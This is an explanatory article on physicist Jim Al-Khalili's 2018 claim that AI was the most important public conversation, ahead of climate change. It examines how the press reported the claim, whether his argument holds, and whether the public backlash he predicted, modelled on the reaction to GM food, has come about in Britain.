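# Jim Al-Khalili's 2018 call to put AI ahead of climate change in public debate

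## What did Al-Khalili say about AI in September 2018, and how was it reported?

In September 2018 the British physicist and broadcaster Jim Al-Khalili told journalists in London that the future of artificial intelligence (AI) had become the most important subject for public discussion, ahead of climate change, terrorism, pandemics, world poverty and antimicrobial resistance (the growing ability of microbes to survive medicines). He was about to become president of the British Science Association (BSA), a charity that promotes public engagement with science (involving people outside science and government in discussing a technology and how to govern it). He warned of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain around the year 2000, but presented himself as an optimist about AI. Newspapers in Britain, and soon outlets in the United States and India, reported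 his remarks in versions that differ enough to change what he seems to have meant.

### The speaker and his platform

Al-Khalili's field was physics, not AI. According to Gresham College's *Professor Jim Al-Khalili CBE FRS*, he received his doctorate in nuclear physics in 1989, has published more than 150 papers, and now works on the foundations of quantum mechanics and on quantum biology. In 2018 he was a professor of physics at the University of Surrey, where he also held a chair in public engagement in science. Far more people knew him from *The Life Scientific*, a BBC Radio 4 programme in which he interviews scientists about their lives and work, and from television documentaries on subjects such as the atom and electricity. His latest film, *The Joy of AI*, aired on BBC Four on 4 September 2018, the day before he met the press.

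The BSA dates from 1831. Katherine Mathieson (2018), in *Scientists & Public Engagement*, a set of slides from her time as its chief executive, put its turnover at about £3 million a year, with some 30 staff in London and 700 volunteers around the country. Its British Science Festival grew out of the association's annual meeting of scientists. The festival's director, Ivvet Modinou, said in BBC Science Focus' *What's on at the British Science Festival 2018* (2018) that the meeting took the name "festival" sometime in the 1990s, that a different place hosts it each year, and that entry is free. In 2018 it ran in Hull from 11 to 14 September. The festival also holds a yearly debate in memory of the 1860 meeting at which Thomas Henry Huxley and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce argued over evolution. The debate's subject in 2018 was plastics. AI was on the programme too, but it was the BSA's president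 who made it prominent that year.

Most of Al-Khalili's listeners would have known AI as a voice assistant on a phone or kitchen speaker, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa. Those who followed the news had also heard of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, the London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The excitement was about machine learning, the building of software that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules written by hand. Much of the progress came from neural networks, machine-learning systems made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. When the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied public views of the technology, only one person in ten in the UK recognised the term "machine learning", according to the society's *You and AI*.

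Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, was familiar from films in 2018 but did not exist. Al-Khalili did not think it was close. In BBC Science Focus' *Exploring Artificial Intelligence with Jim Al-Khalili*, an interview tied to the documentary, he put self-aware machines "many decades" away. Much more limited systems could bring nearly all the dangers he described in his own words at the briefing.

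### What he said at the briefing

Lucas Laursen's *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (2018), published in Fortune on 6 September, dates the press event to 5 September. Sarah Knapton's *Artificial Intelligence is greater concern than climate change or terrorism* (2018), in the Telegraph, gives the fullest version of Al-Khalili's words, quoting him at length.

In the passage that made the news, Al-Khalili said that until perhaps a couple of years earlier, if someone had asked him for the most pressing conversation about our future, he "might have said climate change". Or he might have named terrorism, antimicrobial resistance, the threat of pandemics or world poverty. Now he was "certain" that "the most important conversation we should be having is about the future of AI", because, "for better or for worse", AI would "dominate what happens" with all the others.

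He was also uneasy about the pace of AI's progress. According to the Financial Times report, which the trade site Payments Industry Intelligence reprinted as *Use of artificial intelligence set to face public backlash*, he called it "quite staggering" that AI had lacked serious attention, even from AI researchers, until a few years before. (This is imprecise, since people had been working on AI since the 1950s.) He said the field was now seeing a level of interest, investment and progress that "many people, including myself, feel is happening too fast".

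"Too fast" is best read as meaning that AI was moving faster than the discussion and rules that ought to go with it. The Telegraph's paraphrase, that progress was outrunning "proper scrutiny or regulation", fits this reading. Six months later, in the UK government blog post *We're a global leader in AI* (2019), Al-Khalili wrote, "I do not mean we must try and slow technological progress down." He wanted to speed up the public debate about ethics, transparency and security.

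Al-Khalili's worries about jobs and sabotage got particular attention. He expected robotics and automation to eliminate jobs, mainly low-skilled ones, and complained that there was little research on how the effects would vary across the UK. He also asked what would stop cyber-terrorists from breaking into power grids, transport systems, banks or military installations once AI controlled them, if Russian hackers could meddle in the 2016 American election.

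The Financial Times wrote that "in spite of his warnings" Al-Khalili proclaimed himself an AI optimist. The article doesn't quote him saying so directly, but the rest of it supports the description. He cited an estimate that AI could add $15 trillion a year to the world economy by 2030, called DeepMind "arguably the world's leading AI research company", and suggested that the British public would lose out if Britain failed to use AI fully.

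### Two stories from one briefing

Some reporters covering Al-Khalili's remarks presented AI as the danger, while others wrote that the danger was that a frightened public would turn against AI and Britain would lose its benefits.

The second, the warning of a backlash, was more common. The Jersey Evening Post opened with the prospect that, in Britain, a "fear-driven public backlash" would hold back a technology that might change more than the internet had. ITPro's *AI revolution at risk of 'fear-driven public backlash'* took the same line, as did City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a 'backlash'*, which credited its quotations to the Guardian. Laursen's Fortune report and The Irish Times' *AI may face public backlash, warns British Science Association* also led with the backlash. None of these five reports mentions climate change or that Al-Khalili had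 ranked AI against any other issue.

Knapton's article in the Telegraph is nearly the opposite. It leads on the ranking, calling AI "a greater concern than antibiotic resistance, climate change or terrorism" for Britain's future, and doesn't mention GM crops, a backlash or his optimism. Its choice of quotations on jobs shows the same slant, covering only his remarks on job losses and inequality. The Financial Times, which reported both the ranking and the backlash, printed a more balanced passage in which AI would enhance many jobs, destroy many and create others not yet known.

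The quotations hardly vary between reports. The sentences about a backlash are almost identical in five of them, and the "too fast" remark, which the Irish Times attributes to a Financial Times interview, also appears in the Telegraph. Al-Khalili or the BSA probably handed out a prepared statement. If so, the stories differ much more because of what each outlet selected and how it wrote its headline than because of what each reporter heard.

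Headlines strayed furthest from Al-Khalili's quoted words when other outlets retold the story. Computing's *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial intelligence* has three versions of the claim on one page. The line under the headline calls AI "a greater threat" than climate change, poverty or terrorism, the body calls it "a greater concern", and the quotation below that has "the most important conversation". In the United States, TheBlaze's *Incoming president of British Science Association claims AI bigger threat than terrorism* credited the Telegraph and changed that paper's "concern" to a "threat to Britain". It followed the Telegraph closely enough to repeat a slip, in which terrorists hack "banks of military" installations, where the Financial Times has "banks or military installations". In India, The Siasat Daily widened the claim again, to a bigger threat "to humanity".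 Cyware's *AI 'is a bigger threat than climate change or terrorism'* (2018), an index entry for a Yahoo Finance story of 7 September, shows a headline that put the phrase in quotation marks, as if Al-Khalili had said it.

No report quotes him calling AI the biggest threat. That would be a prediction that AI will, or at least could, do more damage than climate change or a pandemic, whereas calling AI the "most important conversation" is a claim about where public attention should go next. A subject can deserve that attention because it is dangerous, but also because people have barely begun to discuss it while the main decisions are still open. Someone could believe that climate change will do far more harm than AI and still agree with Al-Khalili, because the public had been arguing about the climate for decades and had hardly started on AI.

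His words and his optimism both support the claim about conversation. The phrase "for better or for worse" fits a claim about influence much better than a ranking of threats, since nobody expects a threat to make things better.

The headline writers still had some basis for their wording. Every other item on Al-Khalili's list was a harm, so AI looked like another harm, ranked first, and he went on to mention hackers and lost jobs. The Telegraph's phrase "greater concern" is defensible if a concern is a matter that calls for attention. But most readers will have taken it to mean a worry, as the outlets that copied the story plainly did.

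*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of the arguments against worrying about AI, lists Knapton's Telegraph article among its references.

### The address in Hull

Al-Khalili gave the presidential address the following week. No full text or recording of it appears to be public, so almost all the quotations in circulation come from the preview in London. One exception is in Mathieson's essay for the British Science Association's *Huxley Summit Programme 2018* (2018), printed for a meeting of business leaders, politicians and scientists that November. She quoted him as having said in the address that "the most important conversation of our generation is about the future of AI". She followed this, after an ellipsis, with the prediction that AI will "dominate and dictate how we manage many pressing issues of our time".

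In Hull, Al-Khalili still used the word "conversation", but his claim about the other problems was milder. He had said in London that AI would dominate what happens with "all" of them, whereas in Hull he said it would dominate how we manage "many", and managing a problem is narrower than everything that happens with it. The Hull quotation is a single sentence with a cut in the middle, so it is weak evidence, but it is the only wording from the address on record, and it does not support the "bigger threat" headlines.

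In the government blog post of March 2019, Al-Khalili wrote that he had urged scientists, politicians, teachers and business leaders to be more open about how they develop and use AI, and to make sure the public could trust that AI was not taking away their freedoms or privacy.

### The response

The first reactions came from industry and dealt more with regulation and skills than with the ranking. Knapton quoted Sue Daley, head of AI at techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, who said that "the time for practical action is now". The Telegraph introduced this as a call to control AI, but Daley's own words emphasised conditions that would "drive AI uptake", a new generation of AI experts, and a Britain that led in "responsible and ethical AI". In ITPro, Rupal Karia of the technology company Fujitsu agreed with Al-Khalili that the public needed more education about the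 technology.

Press coverage of the story included two surveys. Knapton reported one by the accountancy firm KPMG, in which 59 per cent of Britons wanted more government regulation and said they were increasingly worried about data privacy and security. KPMG was at the same time promoting a proposal for a "British Standard of Trust", a quality mark for AI and data security. ITPro reported a more positive survey from the software company OpenText, in which about 35 per cent of 2,000 people in the UK said they would feel comfortable working alongside a robot. The two results are compatible. Neither survey, as reported, asked people to compare AI with climate change, so neither bears on which deserved more discussion.

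None of the press reports includes a reply to the ranking from a climate scientist or an AI researcher. The closest thing to a reply came that autumn, when Al-Khalili chaired public discussions with people who worked on AI. On 28 October he hosted a panel in Manchester. The Royal Society's *You and AI at the Manchester Science Festival* (2018) announced that the audience could put questions to the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Neil Lawrence and to Ewa Luger, who studied the ethics of AI. DeepMind supported the event.

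He then chaired the annual lecture of the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a group that lobbies for British research. According to the group's account (CaSE, 2018), he asked Hall and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, whether they could understand why people were concerned about AI. Winfield answered yes and no. He said people should not worry about the machines' intelligence, because the gap between the feared "super intelligence" and the technology of the day was large and might never close. He did worry about political manipulation of the kind he saw in the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election, and about software that guides policing, recommends loans or assesses immigration status.

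Hall thought the conversation about ethics was "absolutely needed", especially on who can do what with people's data. But she said that past booms in the field had given way to "AI winters", when funding dried up, and she expected another winter to follow the current excitement. Al-Khalili, in arguing for putting AI first, assumed that the technology would keep advancing.

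## Why did he rank AI above climate change, and does the argument hold?

### His priorities before and after 2018

Al-Khalili presented the ranking as a recent change of mind, and what he published before 2018 fits this. His October 2013 essay for the New York Times, *Where Science Is Going?*, listed religious extremism, population growth and supplies of energy, food and water as "real problems facing the world today" that science could help with. He was more emphatic about climate change, writing that there was "no longer any denying the worrying transformation of our planet" and that people might have to turn to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. He expected the internet and new "smart" materials to go on changing daily life, but did not mention AI.

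By 2017 AI was among Al-Khalili's concerns, but not at the top. That year he edited *What's Next?*, a collection in which eighteen scientists and other experts wrote about the future. The contents listed in the American Institute of Physics library catalogue begin with demographics, the biosphere and climate change, though the order of chapters isn't a ranking of dangers. In *What's next for the human race?*, an essay promoting the book, he named AI alongside robotics, genetics, geoengineering and nanotechnology as something people should debate carefully. The essay already included two of his 2018 examples, robots replacing workers and cyberterrorism, as well as habitat destruction and population growth. In 2018 he singled out AI from the other technologies and put it ahead of climate change. Making *The Joy of AI* in the meantime probably contributed to this change.

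In the spring of 2019, an interviewer for the innovation foundation Nesta asked Al-Khalili which discoveries or technologies would most change people's lives over the next ten years, and he said it would "without doubt" be AI (*Jim Al-Khalili*, Nesta). That September, BBC Sky at Night Magazine asked him about the biggest challenges facing humanity, and he said climate change was "without doubt the biggest issue facing humanity in my lifetime" (*Jim Al-Khalili on quantum mechanics, lunar exploration and the challenges facing humanity*, 2019). He mentioned AI only later in his reply, along with genetic engineering, as a field whose ethical implications people needed to be aware of.

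The simpler explanation is that he never thought AI a bigger problem than climate change, only a more pressing thing to discuss, though he may have changed his mind back within a year. A bigger difficulty for the ranking is that he went on to tell the magazine that scientists and engineers had plenty of ideas for dealing with the climate, and that the obstacle was "more to do with political will, economics, public acceptability". If he was right, it is hard to see why AI would dominate what happens to the climate.

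### How the argument runs

None of the surviving quotations sets out the case for the ranking in full. Put together from the briefing and from what he wrote and said over the following months, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will strongly affect how climate change, terrorism, pandemics, poverty and antimicrobial resistance turn out, and the effect could be good or bad.
2. Whether it is good or bad depends on choices about rules and control that people have not yet made.
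3. The public has almost no part in those choices.
4. So a public conversation about AI should come before one about any of the other problems.

He consistently stressed the importance of human choices. In the UK government blog post, he wrote that the humans who control technology should concern us, rather than the technology itself. He told BBC Science Focus that people should be more nervous about AI being "still very dumb", with "potentially dumb but powerful people" in control of it. At the briefing, he described one bad outcome in which a few increasingly powerful private companies held the technology, at the expense of jobs, equality and transparency. According to the Financial Times report in Payments Industry Intelligence, he also complained that official bodies in the UK were issuing reports on AI while nobody did enough to involve the wider public.

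The argument has a gap between its last two steps. AI deserves first place in public debate only if that debate can change what companies and governments do, and Al-Khalili never explained how it would. He had already conceded to Nesta that "we cannot stop the rapid advances being made", which left regulation, transparency and training as the things public debate could influence. These are worth influencing, but someone who thinks a handful of companies will decide the course of AI whatever the public says has no reason to accept his conclusion.

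The ranking's meaning also depends on what he was comparing. Little in his quoted words suggests he meant that AI will do more harm than the other problems, and his 2019 answer on climate change is strong evidence that he didn't. The closest statement in the Financial Times, that AI was "more important than all other big issues facing humanity", is the reporter's paraphrase.

Or he could have meant that AI was more neglected. His complaint about public engagement suggests this, and a distinction the astronomer Martin Rees drew a few months later helps explain it. In *On the Future*, a speech to the House of Lords, Rees (2019) called population growth "underdiscussed" but said that climate change was "certainly not under-discussed, though it is under-responded-to". On this view, more public discussion would add little on climate change, where people mostly need to act, but a lot on AI.

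But Al-Khalili's own reason, given in the sentence right after the ranking, was that AI will "dominate what happens" with the other problems. His words support this reading best. The argument also needs the point about neglect, because plenty of things influence every large problem without requiring a national debate. Neglect isn't enough by itself either, or the most obscure subject would always come first. Together, the two points make a reasonable case for talking about AI, but how strong it is depends on whether AI really will dominate what happens with the other problems.

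### Would AI dominate the other five problems?

Climate change is the easiest case to check, because the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has published figures. AI raises emissions through data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it, and can lower them by cutting waste elsewhere. In April 2025 the IEA's *AI and climate change* put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 per cent of the total from burning fuel. AI accounts for only part of that, because data centres do other work too.

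The numbers are growing fast from this low base. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026. The agency expects the electricity use of all data centres to grow from 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. By 2035 they would emit about 350 million tonnes, still only about 2 per cent of the electricity sector's emissions.

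In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what it expected data centres to emit that year. The agency put this cut at around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions (Axios, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, 2025). Most of the applications are mundane, such as software that spots methane leaks in satellite data, adjusts the fuel mix in cement plants, chooses better routes for vehicles or runs heating and air conditioning more efficiently. However, the agency saw "currently no momentum" to ensure such wide use, and warned that the overall effect "could be marginal". Self-driving cars, for example, might draw people away from public transport and cancel some of the gain.

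AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making economies grow. In 2026 the IEA estimated that this growth would add between 1 and 4 per cent to world energy demand in 2035. It put the potential saving from AI at about 3 per cent of final energy consumption. The two percentages have different bases, but they are close enough that the net effect could be an increase or a decrease. In the agency's modelling, energy policy and energy technology also affected demand much more than AI-driven growth did.

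The events of 2026 support that last finding. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the year's main disruption, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, pushed many countries towards electricity and domestic energy sources. The IEA thinks that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but it still projects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Wars, policies and the price of solar panels are affecting emissions and warming far more than AI is. However, the IEA's estimate of savings leaves out any breakthrough that AI might bring. If AI does come to dominate the climate problem, it will probably be through something like a much better battery, whose effect nobody can estimate in advance. On the evidence so far, IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia judged that it was an overstatement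 either to fear that AI would greatly accelerate climate change or to hope that it alone would solve the emissions problem.

His argument about cyberattacks was stronger, though Russian meddling in the 2016 American election was an odd precedent for attacks on AI-controlled power grids. Human hackers and propagandists carried it out, and it shows only that determined people can get into computer systems, whether or not AI runs them. His example also leaves out the danger that attackers will use AI themselves. In 2026 the IEA warned that AI "risks making cyberattacks easier and more powerful" and that a more digital energy sector has new vulnerabilities. It also described AI systems that monitor grids and transformers to prevent outages, so "for better or for worse" is a fair description here.

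A successful attack on a grid would do great damage. Rees told the Lords that cities would be paralysed without electricity, and that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if supply chains failed. At the CaSE lecture that Al-Khalili chaired in 2018, Alan Winfield said that cyber security had to come first because an attacker could make an ethical robot unethical by inverting a single piece of code. "Dominate" may well be the right word for attacks on computer networks, but terrorism with bombs, knives and vehicles depends much more on politics and policing.

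Al-Khalili said nothing specific about how AI would affect pandemics, and the next one began little more than a year after the briefing. Lockdowns, tests and vaccines decided the course of Covid-19, and AI played only a small part in them. This doesn't refute him, because he put no date on his prediction, but it shows how far the technology of 2018 was from dominating what happens in a pandemic. The argument is stronger for pandemics that people might cause. Rees pointed out that building an atomic bomb takes large, special-purpose facilities, whereas biotechnology uses small equipment that also has harmless uses. He recalled that in 2012 two research groups had found it surprisingly easy to make the influenza virus more virulent and more transmissible. If lack of skill is what stops people from repeating such work, AI that supplies the skill would matter a great deal. AI that speeds up vaccine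 development would also matter a great deal.

AI might help with antimicrobial resistance by finding new drugs. Rees expected it to find recipes for better ones by searching through enormous numbers of options, and researchers have since used it to find and design candidate antibiotics, some of which have worked in mice. But a candidate is a long way from a medicine, and a shortage of molecules is only part of the problem. Finding drugs faster doesn't stop people and farms from overusing antibiotics, which makes microbes resistant, or help companies earn more from new antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve.

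The last problem on his list was world poverty, but he talked mostly about jobs in Britain. In the Financial Times report, he said that previous technological revolutions had not led to mass unemployment despite gloomy predictions, but that there was no guarantee AI would follow the precedent. He called heavy government investment in skills "imperative". Knapton set his remarks beside a Bank of England warning from a week earlier that automation threatened the jobs of "large swathes" of the workforce. Al-Khalili sounded calmer in BBC Science Focus, where he called AI "just another in a long line of technologies" to take over human work and was convinced that people would see the benefits in the end. He thought AI was different because nobody yet knew how large its effect would be.

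He may have been wrong to expect low-skilled workers to bear most of the losses. Months later, Rees thought that machines would also take over much routine legal work, accountancy, computer coding and medical diagnosis, while plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s fit Rees's prediction better.

The Asian "tiger" economies grew rich by offering cheap skilled labour. Rees also feared that robots would close this route to countries that are still poor, because companies could bring manufacturing back home. A projection by the IEA and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gives some support to that worry. In it, AI adds to growth mainly in high-income countries and in knowledge-based services, while poorer countries also gain, but less. So even if AI adds the full $15 trillion a year that Al-Khalili cited, the world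 could become more unequal.

Winfield said at the CaSE lecture that the real issue was the political question of how to share automation's benefits. Wendy Hall wanted society to reconsider how it values work that needs human contact, such as care. Public debate could make a real difference to both, and that is a better argument for Al-Khalili's position than any forecast of job losses.

### Objections to putting AI first

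A factor can influence a problem without deserving priority over it. Energy supply, trade, relations between the great powers and climate change all affect the five problems he named. Rees expected changing weather to worsen pressure on food and water within twenty years and to drive migration, so climate change has a large effect on poverty. If the subject that affects all the others should come first, climate change could be put at the top just as easily.

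The best reply is that the rules for AI were mostly unwritten in 2018, and people can influence a technology more easily before companies and public services depend on it. Delay is harmful for the climate too. Evans reports that the world can now get back to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 only after decades above it. But people broadly knew what they had to decide about climate change, while they had hardly agreed on the questions about AI. That is a good reason to start discussing AI soon, but not to give it more money or effort than climate change, and Al-Khalili did not ask for that.

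The evidence for the two risks also differed. Scientists had measured the warming and could already see its effects, whereas much of what Al-Khalili feared from AI in 2018 was conjecture about systems that did not exist, such as power grids under AI control. His defenders can use an argument that Rees made about the climate. Rees thought it worth "paying an insurance premium now" to protect later generations from the worst cases, even though nobody knew how likely those were. The same reasoning applies to AI, and waiting for firm evidence is especially risky with a new technology, because it is harder to change by the time its effects are plain. But this argument is a reason to take a risk seriously, and it doesn't show which risk should come first. Al-Khalili's "certain" was too strong for such a claim, especially since he had written in *Where Science Is Going?* that science cannot "allow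 us to see the future".

Ranking AI above climate change may also draw attention away from the climate. Even if Rees was right that the climate lacked action and not discussion, less discussion could still do harm, because action depends on voters. Al-Khalili told BBC Sky at Night Magazine that the obstacles were political will and public acceptability, and democracies build both through public conversation. There is no evidence that his remarks reduced attention to climate change, and one physicist's press briefing is unlikely to have done so. But he could have made the whole case for discussing AI without the comparison, which got him into the newspapers but added very little to the argument.

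### Geoffrey Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the fundamental work on neural networks, made a similar comparison in May 2023. He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). He added that he did not want to "devalue climate change", which was "a huge risk too", and that he would not tell anyone to stop worrying about it.

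Hinton was comparing threats. Headline writers in 2018 had wrongly presented Al-Khalili as doing the same. Hinton was worried about machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking control, which he called an existential risk, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Al-Khalili worried more about the people in charge of the machines. Hinton's claim was larger but more cautious, since he said "might" where Al-Khalili had said "certain". Neither thought anyone could halt the technology. Hinton dismissed a proposed six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems as "utterly unrealistic", and wanted a lot of resources put into working out what to do.

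Hinton also gave a reason that Al-Khalili could have used. He said the advice on climate change is easy, because "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be all right, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". This oversimplifies climate change, since Rees had warned that tipping points, such as the melting of Greenland's ice, could set off changes lasting long after the warming that caused them. But Hinton was right that people know more about what to do about climate change than about AI. That is a reason to discuss AI even if climate change turns out to do more damage, and it doesn't depend on AI dominating anything.

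## Why did he expect a public backlash against AI, and has one come?

Al-Khalili also argued that without public debate, AI could face the same backlash as GM food. This argument doesn't depend on ranking AI above climate change. Eight years have passed, which is long enough to check his forecast.

### How the backlash was supposed to happen

Al-Khalili said that people were being left out and that a backlash could come "when people realised what was happening", according to the Financial Times report in Payments Industry Intelligence. The Guardian's *AI revolution 'at risk of being stifled in UK by fear-driven backlash'* (2018) describes what he thought would follow. Politicians would come to see AI as a "poisoned chalice" and give it less priority, and regulations might "come too late". Public services would then fail to use AI to its full potential, which could increase inequality. Meanwhile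 the technology would spread, "uncontrolled and unregulated", in the hands of a few very powerful companies.

He didn't explain how weak public services would lead to inequality. He may have meant that people who can afford private doctors and tutors would get the benefits of AI anyway, while people who rely on the state would not.

A bigger difficulty is that Al-Khalili warned of a backlash but then described what would follow if the public became "disengaged", which is nearly the opposite. Angry voters pressure politicians, who often respond with rules or bans, whereas bored voters leave ministers and companies to do as they like. The two can be connected, since people who have ignored a technology for years may react angrily once it affects them, and politicians may avoid a subject because it makes voters angry. But late regulation and unchecked companies follow much more easily from indifference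 than from anger, and the public reacted to GM food with anger.

### What happened to GM food

In the 1990s British supermarkets sold cans of GM tomato purée next to the ordinary kind. The GM cans were clearly labelled and about 18 per cent cheaper by weight, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. The argument over GM food had begun by the time the stock ran out, and the shops did not reorder.

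Opposition to GM food was already high. In polls by the research company MORI, collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, 50 per cent of people opposed it in 1996 and 58 per cent did in 1998. Greenpeace and GeneWatch, both critical of GM, were partners in those two polls. In March 1998, the frozen-food chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-label food by 1 May. Its founder wrote in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"* that this was "very much my personal decision".

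Marks & Spencer followed on 16 March 1999 and Sainsbury's a day later, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). Tesco, the biggest chain, held out until late April, when it gave way on the same day as the food manufacturer Unilever. The Independent reported that this came only hours after a cabinet minister had made a "staunch defence" of GM crops. By December, Houchin (1999) wrote in *Supermarkets raise resistance to GM produce* that shoppers would struggle to find an own-label product with a GM ingredient in it. Al-Khalili placed the backlash in "the early days of the millennium", but by then supermarkets had nearly finished removing GM ingredients from their own-label products.

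A minority of customers was enough to bring this about. Tesco acted after a survey in which one shopper in four wanted GM products removed. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when the peers asked how many, it said a rather small percentage. Even fewer customers actively wanted GM food, so the shops had little to lose. Tesco's technical director said in Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* (1999) that customers saw "no new benefits" in the products.

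The government held its public debate, GM Nation?, in June and July 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. Coghlan reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003) that at least 8,000 people attended more than 600 meetings. Just over half of the active participants wanted GM crops never to be grown in the UK. However, opponents of GM had urged their supporters to attend, and observers counted five opponents for every person who was in favour or neutral. Nick Pidgeon, who led the team evaluating the debate, said in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated. MORI's survey for his university in the summer of 2003 found that 36 per cent of respondents opposed GM food, 13 per cent favoured it and 39 per cent did neither.

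The organisers also recruited 77 people with no stake in GM and gave them two weeks to look into it. They became somewhat more open to medical uses of GM and to its benefits for poorer countries, but more worried on most other points, and many who were undecided at first came to oppose GM food. This is awkward for Al-Khalili, because involving the public was the main safeguard he proposed against a backlash.

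He could reply that the GM Nation? debate came years too late. According to GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), many participants suspected that the government had already made its decision, and MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and complained that it had too little money. In Research Professional News' *We took wrong approach to GM foods, says Defra adviser* (2015), Ian Boyd, chief scientific adviser at the environment department, said that the government and scientists had increased resistance by paying too little attention to public scepticism. An earlier debate might have gone better. But the good reason to consult people is that they are entitled to a say, and GM Nation? gives little reason to expect that consultation will make them like a technology more.

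The GM case also ended differently from the future Al-Khalili described, in which a backlash leaves companies free to do as they please. Public anger drove the biotechnology companies' products out of British supermarkets, and European governments stopped approving new GM crops for five years. For AI to follow his version, politicians would have to keep it out of public services but be unable to keep it out of offices and phones. Although GM food is no precedent for this, it is plausible for software, which crosses borders much more easily than soya does.

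### A familiar comparison

British scientists had been worrying about "another GM" for years. In the 2000s they worried that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, would provoke a similar backlash, and Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues examined that speculation in *From Bio to Nano*. In the week of Al-Khalili's address in Hull, Nerlich (2018) pointed out in *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* that the expected outcry over nanotechnology had never come, either despite all the public engagement or because of it. She thought AI might be different because it had already captured people's imaginations, and she named Al-Khalili among the more nuanced voices on the subject.

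Others had also made the comparison with AI before him. Ten months before the September 2018 briefing, Sample (2017), in *Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn*, quoted evidence that two London universities had sent to a House of Lords committee. Imperial College feared a reaction like the one against GM food "should serious accidents occur", and University College London feared one if several uses of AI "developed badly". Both expected AI's failures to cause the backlash, whereas Al-Khalili put more weight on people being left out. Making AI safer would address the universities' worry, but people who resent having had no say may still object to it even if it works perfectly.

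Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, made the comparison with GM crops again in July 2023. She told MPs she hoped an international AI summit that autumn would discuss "public acceptability". When one of them asked what she meant, she replied, "Do you remember what happened with GM crops? Let's not do that again." The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023), also records her calling herself "a real AI optimist". She shared Al-Khalili's forecast of a backlash and his optimism about AI, but she did not put AI ahead of climate change, which she told the same MPs was "the defining issue for our age". The MP Dawn Butler answered that people would accept AI only if they felt safe, and that the government's plans for regulating it were too light.

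### His remedies

Al-Khalili wanted schools to teach AI, though he compared changing the curriculum to "shifting a giant tanker in the middle of the ocean". He also wanted regulation, more openness from developers, public money for skills and training, and public education programmes to dispel myths.

In a UK government blog post in March 2019, Al-Khalili repeated the warning and called for "wider public engagement, consultation and debate on the ethics of AI", with young people taking part. He also said that Britain should not give up its lead in AI research. He did not want to slow the technology down, so one possible conclusion of the debate, that AI should be developed more slowly or not at all, was unwelcome from the start. Participants in GM Nation? had suspected much the same of their debate.

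He acted on his own advice. His Royal Society panel in Manchester sold out, and members of the public sent in the questions beforehand, according to the University of Edinburgh's *You & AI (Royal Society Panel)* (2018). At the CaSE lecture, before nearly 200 of the group's members and collaborators, he asked what part the government should play in public understanding of AI. Alan Winfield suggested a national conversation about something concrete, such as how driverless cars would change cities. In November the British Science Association listed him on a panel at its Huxley Summit that would ask how businesses could make products "which won't create a public backlash".

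These events were useful but small, and most people who buy a ticket to hear about AI are already interested in it. The Manchester panel let the public question experts, while the Huxley Summit panel was about how to keep the public from objecting. Al-Khalili combined these two ideas in his remedies without distinguishing them.

### Attitudes and use in Britain

British opinion has turned against AI, though not overwhelmingly. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain in June 2026 and found that 38 per cent thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25 per cent in August 2024, while 13 per cent saw more benefits and 43 per cent thought the two were equal. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose from 14 per cent in November 2023 to 27 per cent. The share who agreed barely changed, so the growth in scepticism probably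 came mostly from people who had been undecided. "Don't know" answers on risks and benefits fell from 12 to 5 per cent over the same period. Al-Khalili conflated hostility with disengagement, and Britain has ended up closer to hostility.

These figures are close to those for GM food. In MORI's 2003 survey, 42 per cent thought the risks of GM food outweighed the benefits and 20 per cent thought the reverse. The questions were worded differently, but judged by opinion alone, AI in 2026 is about as unpopular in Britain as GM food was when the government held its debate.

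Whatever people say about AI, many of them use it. DSIT (2026), the UK government's science and technology department, found that 59 per cent of UK adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images, in the previous three months. Worldwide, more than a billion people use AI.

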